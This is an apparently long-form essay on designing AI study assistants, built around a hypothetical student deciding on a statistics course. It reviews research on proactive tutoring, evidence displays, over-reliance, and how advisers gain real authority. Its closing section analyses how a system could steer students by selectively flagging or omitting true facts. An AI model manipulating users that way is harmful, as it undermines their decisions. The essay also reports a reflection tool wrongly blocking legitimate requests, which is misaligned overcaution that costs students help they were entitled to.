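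These numbers contain value judgements, so it matters who sets them. A university worried about its failure rate could give silence such a low value that the assistant interrupts every student with a weak record too often. Lena has a better claim to set them because it is her time and her plan. But she can't easily put a value on a warning she has never received, and an anxious student may mute the warnings they most need. The university could reasonably publish default settings and let Lena change them, while ensuring that a very short list of notices, such as registration deadlines, always reaches her.

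Deciding when to help is harder in education than in a calendar, because a student who gets help before she has struggled may learn less. Horvitz's utilities measure how well the system serves the user's present goal. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this problem, which researchers call the assistance dilemma. In principle a designer could add the value of practice to the score for silence, but nobody has a good estimate of that value for a decision like Lena's.

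### What happens when the system waits

A system that waits to be asked leaves the learner in charge and doesn't interrupt her, but many learners never ask. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in the treated grades practised mathematics on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The tutor gave hints and asked questions instead of supplying answers.

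Almost every student (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But in the second year, for which the researchers had message records, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI, based on earlier research.

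These students had free software, time set aside in the school day and a teacher in the room, so lack of access can't explain the low use. They may have asked so rarely because they didn't notice they needed help, didn't know what to ask, or preferred to guess again. All of these could apply to Lena, who has no reason to ask about failure rates if it hasn't occurred to her that she might fail.

In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. They compared use before and after the change within one year, which is weaker evidence than the trial itself. An open chat window still leaves the student to think of something to say. After the trial ended, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates the tutor throughout practice.

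### What happens when the system speaks first

A system that starts the conversation can get more people to talk to it. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment in which Otmani and colleagues randomly assigned 81 learners to one of two AI mentors during a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem. One mentor waited for questions, while the other sent short prompts at natural breaks, such as the start of a new chapter, and held back for a while if the learner had just used it.

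| | Mentor waits | Mentor speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages exchanged | 2.89 | 10.51 |
| Learners who never used the mentor | 31.8% | 8.1% |

In this experiment, learners whose mentor spoke first had much more conversation, covered more topics and attempted more answers. Both groups improved on a test, but the difference in learning between them wasn't statistically significant. Learners whose mentor waited reported more choice and control.

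Kotalwar and colleagues tested a more selective tutor with 117 adults who had studied calculus before. The adults worked on paper for 35 minutes under a phone camera. One group's tutor could not see the page, another's looked at it only when the learner sent a message, and a third group's tutor also checked the page at intervals and could speak first. The third tutor waited by default. It stepped in at once if it saw a clear, consequential error, and otherwise only if the learner had been stuck on the same step for some time. A pause alone did not count as being stuck. After either the tutor or the learner sent a message, the tutor stayed quiet for a while.

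It sent an average of 4.2 unrequested messages per learner, alongside 16.2 replies. Learners who received unrequested help rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often. Test scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine across the whole sample, with no detectable difference between the three groups. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.9 points, most of the average improvement, so a useful effect remains possible. Based on the scores, the tutor that spoke first may have helped people with little prior knowledge most. Kotalwar and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis for a larger study, because the pattern was not statistically significant and they looked for it only after seeing the results.

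Whether the system spoke first made a large difference to the amount of conversation in Otmani's experiment but no detectable difference in this one, probably because people stuck on calculus problems already had plenty to ask, while people watching a video did not. If so, taking the initiative matters most when the learner has no obvious reason to start a conversation. Lena is in that position until she learns about the failure rate.

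A system that speaks first may also change how learners reason. In *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 79 medical and nursing students write short analyses of charts about nurses' teamwork. Half used an AI agent that only answered requests, and half used one that asked six guiding questions in a fixed order and responded to their answers. Conversations with the questioning agent linked concepts and evidence more closely, while those with the other agent focused more on facts and procedure.

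The students then wrote another analysis without AI. Those who knew more about generative AI did better, particularly at integrating the charts and thinking critically. This link appeared among students whose agent had waited but not among those whose agent had asked questions. That would make sense if questions help people who don't know what to ask for, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The questioning agent also followed a script written by experts, so its effects may come as much from good questions as from the agent speaking first. It asked a question when a chart opened and another after each answer, whether or not the student needed one.

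### The cost of interrupting

Much depends on whether the system can tell when someone is stuck, but a person who is still thinking can look the same from outside. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared a programming assistant that waited for a prompt with two that could send messages or write code unasked, one of which also showed its cursor and signalled its intentions on screen. Kotalwar and colleagues report that suggestions triggered by inactivity sometimes felt like interruptions because the programmers were still thinking.

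One remedy is to let users set how long a pause must last before the AI helps. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free a red one. Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and five cents for every move the AI made. One group could press a help button. A second group chose in advance how many seconds of inactivity would trigger help and how many moves the AI would then make. A third group had no AI.

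People performed similarly with the button and the timer. Those with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for those with the button. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got, so it is suggestive at best. Preferences also seemed to depend on how people worked. In the group without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would prefer help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted help after failed attempts. The AI in this experiment moved the cars itself, and the researchers didn't measure whether players got better at the puzzles. The idea that applies to Lena is letting her set the conditions for help before she needs it.

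Unrequested help can also feel like a judgement. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked full-time workers to imagine preparing a presentation with help from an AI or a colleague. In their first experiment, with 761 people, unrequested help led people to report more threat to their sense of being competent and independent. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the system again. The second experiment, with 571 people, compared an AI that offered help and waited for an answer with one that had already drafted the presentation. The offer was no less threatening than the draft, with average threat scores of 2.93 and 2.84 respectively, compared with 2.47 for help that the worker had requested.

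This matters for the worked example, which assumes that an unwelcome question does little harm. If such a question has a value of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the threshold for asking rises from 0.33 to 0.5. "You may fail statistics" could hurt more than an offer to help with slides. However, the differences were modest, and the participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary situation. Kotalwar's learners, who used a real tutor, mostly found unrequested help supportive. The finding also doesn't weaken the case for asking Lena before changing her plan, because the decision is hers whether or not the question makes her feel better.

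Harari and Amir propose, among other remedies, letting people choose how much initiative a system takes, snooze its suggestions and undo its changes. Students seem to want something similar. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 52.4% wanted a tutor to start with small hints when it noticed they were stuck, then gradually give more help. Another 24.2% wanted help only on request, 20.3% welcomed unprompted reminders or assistance, and 3.0% rejected unprompted help entirely.

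Lena could lose a term if she misses a warning, while a well-timed question takes a few seconds and perhaps hurts her pride. That favours speaking up once but not repeating the warning every day, since each repetition interrupts her again and tells her nothing new. A good moment would be when she opens the registration page, because she has then finished her previous task, and research that Kotalwar and colleagues review found interruptions less disruptive between tasks.

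### When the system tells the learner to reflect

Some systems interrupt learners to protect their agency. ChatWise, a browser extension from the workshop that Fan and colleagues ran with 18 graduate students, reads what a student types into ChatGPT and gives advice on planning, monitoring and evaluating the work. For example, it might ask a student who wants a list of options to say first what she has already considered. The researchers ask "who regulates the regulator?" because a tool meant to protect students' agency also decides when they should stop and think.

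Some students valued the interruptions. One said that ChatWise helped her "snap out of autopilot mode". Others thought it had misjudged them. One had solved a programming problem himself and wanted help with a small formatting error, but got a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed its advice to break a problem into smaller steps, but ChatWise still treated each step as too direct a request. In both cases ChatWise applied a general idea of good learning to someone who had already done the thinking.

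The students then sketched improvements, most of which would give them more control over the tool.

| What went wrong | What students proposed |
|---|---|
| Advice came after ChatGPT had given the answer | Suggestions that appear before the student sends a request |
| Advice covered the conversation | A separate side panel, or a small marker that opens on demand |
| Advice vanished before they could use it | A saved history of earlier advice |
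| ChatWise misread what they were doing | Ways to dismiss the advice or reply to it, and a memory of what it had said before |
| Advice was too basic | Settings for experience, detail and tone |

Ten of the 17 individual storyboards placed the advice before the student sent a request, because students have little reason to reflect once they have a finished answer. But a checkpoint before every request would give ChatWise more control over the pace of work. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend letting students go ahead anyway, put the advice off, or come back to it later.

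A dismiss button protects the student's authority but may defeat the purpose of the tool. In the chat logs, students tended to skip the reflection when they wanted complete code or a complete draft, which is when they were handing over the most work. They also skipped it when they only wanted changes to wording or format, where reflection would have added little. A dismiss button treats both cases alike. The evidence doesn't show how to separate them, because the students already had backgrounds in areas such as AI and learning analytics, the tasks were short, and the researchers did not build or test the redesigned versions.

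The timer in the Rush Hour experiment suggests a possible compromise in which the learner sets the rule before she is tempted to break it. At the start of term, Lena could tell her assistant to ask one question before she registers for any course with a high failure rate: "What will you do if it goes badly?" She would have chosen the interruption herself, and she could still skip the question on the day. At the end of term, her adviser could ask how often she had skipped it and whether she wanted to keep the rule.

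## Showing evidence with or without a recommendation

Once Lena opens the registration page, her assistant could show her the 30% figure and leave her to weigh it, or it could add "I think you should postpone" and give reasons. In experiments, recommendations with explanations have mostly worked less well than designers expected. Designers long assumed this combination would work best, because people could follow good advice and use the explanation to catch bad advice. One response is to leave the recommendation out, but whether that helps seems to depend on what people see instead.

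### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The names probably biased the vote, and people's taste in friends may not predict how they use software. Most decision-support software nonetheless works like Bluster. Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

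An evaluative system may begin by ruling out unlikely options. The person then picks an option to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The person can compare any two options, in any order. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible conditions. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. The tool lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

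A conventional explanation leaves out evidence against the recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommends postponing, and Lena asks why she shouldn't take the course now. She would get the reasons for postponing and against taking it now, but she wouldn't learn that 70% of comparable students passed. If she still disagreed, the explanation would give her no evidence to support her view.

Miller also argues that evidence on every option suits the way good decision makers already think, which is to start from a hunch and test it. He cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best were those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A second-year student's hunch about her degree is probably worth less than a trainee doctor's hunch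 about a patient, but Lena does have one, which is to take the course now. An evaluative assistant might show her something like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Take statistics now | 70% of comparable students passed; later courses stay on schedule | 30% failed; she has a weak mark in the prerequisite |
| Take it now with tutoring | Places are free this term | Five hours a week; no figures on whether tutoring helped similar students |
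| Postpone | No risk of failing it this term | Two later courses must wait; no figures on how students who waited fared |

The missing figures belong in the table, because a recommendation to postpone would have hidden them. The table still doesn't show how much a delay matters to Lena. Miller concedes that evaluative AI, like the approaches he criticises, does not help people work out how much the outcomes matter to those affected.

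### The weight-of-evidence formula

To fill in such a table automatically, software needs a rule for deciding which side a fact belongs on and how much it counts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. Let h be a hypothesis, such as "Lena will fail statistics", and let x be a fact about her. Then:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

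P(x | h) is how common the fact is among students who failed, and P(x | not h) is how common it is among those who passed. If the fact is more common among those who failed, the weight is positive and the fact supports the hypothesis. If it is more common among those who passed, the weight is negative and the fact counts against the hypothesis. If it is equally common in both groups, the weight is zero.

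The weights are useful because they add up. The odds of failing are the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing, and by Bayes' rule:

log odds after seeing x = log odds before + woe(h | x)

Suppose Lena got a weak mark in the prerequisite course, as did 60% of the students who later failed statistics and 20% of those who passed. She also attended every tutorial in that earlier course, as did 30% of those who failed and 60% of those who passed. With these invented figures and natural logarithms, the calculation runs as follows:

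| Fact | Ratio | Weight | Odds of failing | Risk of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Weak prerequisite mark | 60/20 = 3 | +1.10 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Full tutorial attendance | 30/60 = 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.64 | 39% |

Counting students gives the same answer without logarithms. Of 1,000 comparable students, 300 fail and 700 pass. A weak mark is recorded for 180 of those who fail and 140 of those who pass, so 180 of the 320 students with a weak mark fail, or 56%. Of those 320, 54 who fail and 84 who pass also have full attendance, so 54 of the 138 students with both fail, or 39%.

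The second step assumes that the two facts are independent within each group, meaning that among students who fail, those with weak marks attend tutorials as often as everyone else, and the same holds among students who pass. Le and colleagues make this assumption by using a "naive Bayes" classifier, though they note that other probabilistic models would work too. The assumption can easily be false. Suppose that among students with weak marks, 40% of those who passed and 40% of those who failed attended every tutorial. This is compatible with all the figures above, but attendance would then add no information about a student with a weak mark, and Lena's risk would stay at 56%.

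The 30% starting point can also cause an error. If the assistant had already used prerequisite marks to choose the comparable students, the 30% would include the effect of a weak mark, and adding the mark's weight would count it twice.

Le and colleagues also suggest that people adjust the weights. A doctor may see that the software has treated dense hair as strong evidence about a skin lesion, and can ignore that evidence. Lena might discount her weak mark because she was ill that term. If she dropped it altogether, her risk would be 18%. The formula would give the same figure whether she had a good reason or was throwing out the fact she liked least.

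Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a different basis, computational argumentation, in which software represents claims along with the arguments for and against them. This would suit Lena's objection about her illness better than a number would, because the objection could be recorded as an argument against the mark. The paper is a position paper that sets out a research agenda, and it does not test whether people decide better this way.

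### Two experiments that disagree

Le and colleagues tested the weight-of-evidence approach with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about that price. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it concerned. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, with no prediction.

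| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence about an unnamed price | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence about all three prices were much less likely to make the same mistake as the AI, and somewhat more likely to disagree with it when it was right. They took no longer than the others. For the two groups that saw no prediction, "reliance" means agreement with a prediction the researchers had hidden, so it isn't quite the same as accepting advice. Some of those people would have made the same mistake without any help, but the experiment had no group without AI to show how many.

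A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If Lena puts her risk of failing at 40%, she scores 0.4² = 0.16 if she passes and 0.6² = 0.36 if she fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Le and colleagues apply the score to people's confidence in their own answers, so a wrong answer given with low confidence adds little to it. Someone who gave each price a one-third chance and picked at random would average 0.22, better than any of the groups. The improvement from 0.29 to 0.27 therefore reflects a better match between confidence and correctness, and doesn't by itself show how many more answers people got right.

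Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age, education and part-time work. More accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6.

| Help | People | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
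|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that had to request evidence, which was designed to match Miller's proposal, had the worst average Brier score, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only 63% of its members opened both the supporting and the opposing evidence for all four individuals. Afterwards, people who had worked without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts they had considered, while those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people in the AI groups may have left some of the thinking to the software.

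Several differences in design could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, so people didn't have to choose to look at it. They also chose the questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which gave people far more chances to benefit from resisting it. Kornowicz's model was right for 15 of the 20 people in his pool. On its own it scored 0.178, barely better than people without help, so even perfect use of it would have improved their estimates little. With only four estimates per person, each average was also noisy.

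The two studies' results are also more similar than they look. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who always saw evidence scored 0.185, and people who saw evidence with a recommendation scored 0.201. This is the closest match to Le's main comparison, and the gap is in the same direction and of similar size, though it may be due to chance. Le's largest effect was on over-reliance, which Kornowicz did not report. Designers can reasonably conclude that evidence helps only when it is on the screen, and that it helps most where the AI is often wrong.

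Accuracy alone may also miss some of a design's effects on people's decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, with no AI, with a recommendation in one of three forms, or with evidence alone. The experiment measured their ability to detect the theme separately from their general readiness to say yes. As the title indicates, designs that produce equal performance can still shift that readiness. In Lena's case, two displays could lead to the same number of good decisions while one made students more inclined to postpone.

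### Earlier attempts to make people think first

Before Miller's proposal, researchers had tried to keep the recommendation but delay it. They borrowed the "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where a checklist or a pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. In one, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds and were told that the AI was processing the image.

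The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

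Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI did far better than either group that had it. Forcing functions also did not improve overall performance. The three versions of the forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another.

Lena's university would also want to know whether students learn anything from the help. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each idea, such as that avocados are high in fat, came up in one question before the help, one with it and one after it. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, so 0.34 is about a third of the way from the starting score to a perfect one. They ran a separate experiment for each kind of help, and each also included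 questions where people learned only whether they had been right.

| Help | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards with right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own choice first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only an explanation without a recommendation helped them learn significantly more than simple feedback did. A repeat of that experiment with new participants had the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people who had to work out the answer from the explanation processed it more deeply. Choosing an answer before seeing the AI's didn't have this effect, perhaps because people then simply accepted or rejected the AI's answer.

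This is the best evidence for withholding a recommendation from a learner, but the task was very easy to learn from. Once you know that avocados are high in fat, you can usually see which meal has more. The AI was also always correct, and the final questions came within minutes. In Le's harder task, people who saw evidence about an unnamed price often ignored it because they couldn't tell what it implied. They rejected the hidden prediction in 41% of cases where it was right. So an explanation has to be clear enough for the learner to reason from. Lena may learn little from "Your risk is 39%", but she would know what to revise if she read that "most students who fail struggle with the algebra from the earlier course".

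*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if professionals see an AI's results before or after making their own judgement. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results together with the image, and the others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. They found the AI less useful, and judging first did not take them longer.

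Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once improved only marginally, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its mistakes. Judging first protects people from bad advice partly by making them less open to all advice. Lena might hold on to her plan for the same reason if she had to defend it in writing before she saw the failure rate.

### Tutors, fact-checkers and trainee teachers

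More recent studies use large language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Good praise should, for example, credit the student's effort and not just say "good job". GPT-4, now an old model, supplied a verdict that was right 80% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants saw the verdict alone, with written reasoning, with highlighted phrases, or with both.

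Written reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. On questions where the AI was wrong, tutors answered 66% incorrectly when they saw only its verdict and 75% when they also saw its reasoning. These questions were hard, since tutors got 52% of them wrong without any AI. On questions where the AI was right, adding the reasoning lowered tutors' error rate from 21% to 16%. The reasoning made the AI more persuasive without helping people tell when it was right, and it had no significant effect on accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy. People took longer with both kinds of explanation.

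Overall, the tutors got 71% correct and the people without training got 75%, because the tutors rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. Neither group matched the AI's 80%. The tutors were more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at knowing when to do so. Chen and colleagues arranged for the AI to be right on the first five questions in every condition, which may have encouraged people to trust it.

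People open evidence more often when it is within easy reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight factual claims. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and its level of certainty, and participants could open two source documents in the same window. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, which put the evidence behind external links, only 10–28% clicked.

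Participants reported basing their decisions on the documents more often than on the AI's explanation or anything else. But explanations partly replaced reading, since people were less likely to open all the evidence with either of two kinds of written explanation (55% and 57%) than without one (83%). The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdict. People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, so they still over-relied on the AI even with access to the documents. Some also treated numbers as a sign of a good source, although the researchers had removed all information about where the documents came from. Lena might find "30%" convincing just because it is a number.

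Every participant saw a verdict, so this experiment can't show what evidence alone would do. In the first trial sessions before the experiment, participants had to decide for themselves whether each claim was true. They concentrated on the documents and paid so little attention to the AI that the researchers changed the question. Those sessions involved only three people, but they suggest that people will read evidence if it is in front of them and they have a real question to answer.

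In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) also tested whether it matters if people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Each of 59 trainee teachers predicted the final grades of 25 students from facts such as earlier marks and absences. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other saw it only after making their own. The two groups' errors did not differ significantly, but those who predicted first were less confident in their final answers, especially when they disagreed with the AI.

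Wang and colleagues treat the loss of confidence as a problem for designers to fix, but their finding that higher confidence was linked to larger errors gives some reason to doubt this. A trainee who disagrees with the AI and becomes less sure may have noticed that the case is hard. Still, neither this study nor Fogliato's supports a general rule that people who judge first decide better.

### The costs of evidence, and when to recommend

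In Kornowicz's experiment, showing evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to a judgement that took 41 seconds with a recommendation alone. That extra time is trivial for a decision Lena makes once a term, but not for a teacher who marks 200 short answers. Participants did not report significantly more mental effort, but they made only four estimates, which may have been too few to tire them.

People may also dislike the designs that protect them. Buçinca's participants found the forcing functions more complex than suggestions shown immediately. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted it more and liked the system more tended to do worse. A university that chose a design by student preference could easily pick the one that misled students most.

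The benefits also vary with "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, people high in this trait learned more from explanations alone than people low in it (0.39 against 0.26). Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern across the whole task when the AI was wrong. Forcing functions raised the share of correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not a significant change. Students who already like to weigh options may therefore gain most from an evidence display, while those who find it tiring may need an adviser to go through it with them.

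A plain recommendation is sometimes better, and Le's figures allow a rough estimate of when. Replacing the prediction with evidence about all three prices reduced over-reliance by 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 7. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the two effects would cancel out when the AI was right about 76% of the time. Above that, the recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes. The true threshold could be lower, since people who reject a wrong prediction may pick another wrong answer, or higher, if people rely even more on an accurate AI. The estimate comes from one task, but it shows why an evidence display that helps with an unreliable AI can do harm with a reliable one.

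Accuracy matters only if everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer, as they do for the price of a house and, more or less, for the next practice problem in a statistics tutor. A recommendation also makes sense when someone must make hundreds of similar decisions or has no time to compare options. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) applies evaluative AI to people who report illegal content to online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, on the grounds that they are responsible for the report and need to reason about the law themselves.

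Lena's decision fits Miller's description because it comes up rarely, she lives with the result, and the right answer depends partly on how she feels about a delay. The assistant also has no figures on what happened to students who waited, so it has no record of good advice that would justify a recommendation. It should therefore start by showing the evidence on all three options, already open on the screen, and mark missing information as clearly as the evidence it has.

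She may still ask what the AI would do. Refusing to answer would irritate her, and she could quickly ask another chatbot. The AI could reasonably show the evidence first, ask which way she is leaning and why, and then, if she wants a recommendation, give one along with the best case against it. That way she sees the failure rate before committing to a plan and has a chance to learn from the evidence before getting advice. Each step has some support in the experiments, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on students choosing courses.

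## How the choice of evidence can steer the learner's decision

An assistant that shows Lena evidence without a recommendation leaves the decision to her, but it still chooses which facts she sees, in what order and in what words. Those choices can largely determine what she does, even if every fact is true and she reasons correctly.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied a version of this problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. One of their examples is top executives who rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will rarely do so if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

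In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first. Some are so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Either party can investigate, which takes effort. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite. On average this is worth a fraction α of B to her, and she accepts it because it is better than nothing. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect:

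E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose Lena is the boss and the assistant is her subordinate. She works out which plan suits her best 20% of the time, the assistant is informed 90% of the time, and its favourite plan is worth 60% as much to her as her own favourite. She follows the assistant when it is informed and she hasn't worked out her best plan, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If her best plan is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, she can expect 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.63, compared with 0.2 if she ignored the assistant. She is sensible to follow it, but it has real authority over most of these decisions.

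Aghion and Tirole also show that the boss investigates less when she trusts the subordinate's aims, has too much else to do, or must decide quickly. All three could apply to a student who trusts her assistant and has five courses to choose before registration closes.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that must give the final say to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's preferred option with probability E, without effort. The person has to work to find her own preferred option, and the organisation's preferred option is worth only a fraction β as much to her. The better the AI is, the less she gains by investigating, so she investigates less.

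With the simplest cost of effort in the paper, a person who holds the decision becomes informed with probability 1 − βE. She accepts the AI's choice when it is informed and she is not, which happens with probability βE × E. If β is 0.5, this gives:

| How often the AI is informed | How often Lena is informed if she decides | How often she accepts the AI's choice | How often Lena is informed if the AI decides |
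|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 8% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 20% |

Doubling the AI's reliability quadruples the share of decisions in which its choice prevails, even though Lena keeps the right to decide. Giving her that right still helps, because she investigates more than she would if the AI decided. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI, or even a biased one, to keep people working. A university could hardly justify giving students worse evidence for that reason. Also, effort matters in the model only because it improves the choice, whereas Lena needs practice at making such choices.

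Neither paper tests its model on data. Both assume that people know how reliable their adviser is and how closely its aims match their own, but Lena may not know either of these things.

### Steering with true statements

In both of these models, the adviser proposes an option. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can also steer a decision by choosing what evidence to gather. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full result honestly. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows he wants a conviction.

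The same numbers apply to students deciding whether to take a statistics course. Suppose 30% of them would fail, and the system can tell exactly which ones. Students consider failing the course as bad as postponing it needlessly, so they postpone only if their risk of failing appears to be at least 50%. Without further information, each student sees a 30% risk and takes the course. If the system told each student whether they would fail, 30% would postpone.

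A system that wants postponements can do better by flagging every student who would fail and three in seven of those who would pass. Out of 1,000 students:

| | Would fail | Would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 400 | 400 |

A flagged student who knows this rule correctly calculates that her risk of failing is 300/600, or 50%, and postpones. So 60% of students postpone, twice as many as would fail, even though the system gives only true information and discloses its entire rule.

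This works because correct reasoning requires only that the risks students infer average out to the true rate: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Students without a flag learn that they will certainly pass, but they would have taken the course anyway, so reassuring them doesn't reduce the number of postponements. The largest share of students the system can persuade to postpone is the true rate divided by the threshold, here 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If students postponed at a 40% risk, it could persuade 75% of them.

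The students as a group gain nothing from the flags. The 300 who would fail postpone and the 400 without a flag pass, so 700 make the right choice, the same number as if everyone had taken the course with no information. Showing each student the information the system had would have led all 1,000 to the right choice.

Real systems can't predict failure this well, which limits how far they can steer students. Suppose the best available prediction gives a quarter of students a 60% risk of failing and the rest a 20% risk. Honest reporting would lead 25% to postpone. By also flagging some of the lower-risk students, the system could raise this only to 33%. But real students may not know the rule or do the arithmetic, and some might treat a flag as near-certain failure. The earlier 60% figure is therefore what is possible under ideal conditions, not a forecast for a university's system.

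A simpler method is to leave out a reassuring fact. Lena has a weak mark in the prerequisite course but attended every tutorial. In the earlier weight-of-evidence calculation, her risk was 56% with the mark alone and 39% with both facts. If her threshold is 50%, she postpones when the assistant shows her only the mark and takes the course when it shows her both. The 56% is a correct estimate for students with a weak mark, but the assistant also knew about her attendance.

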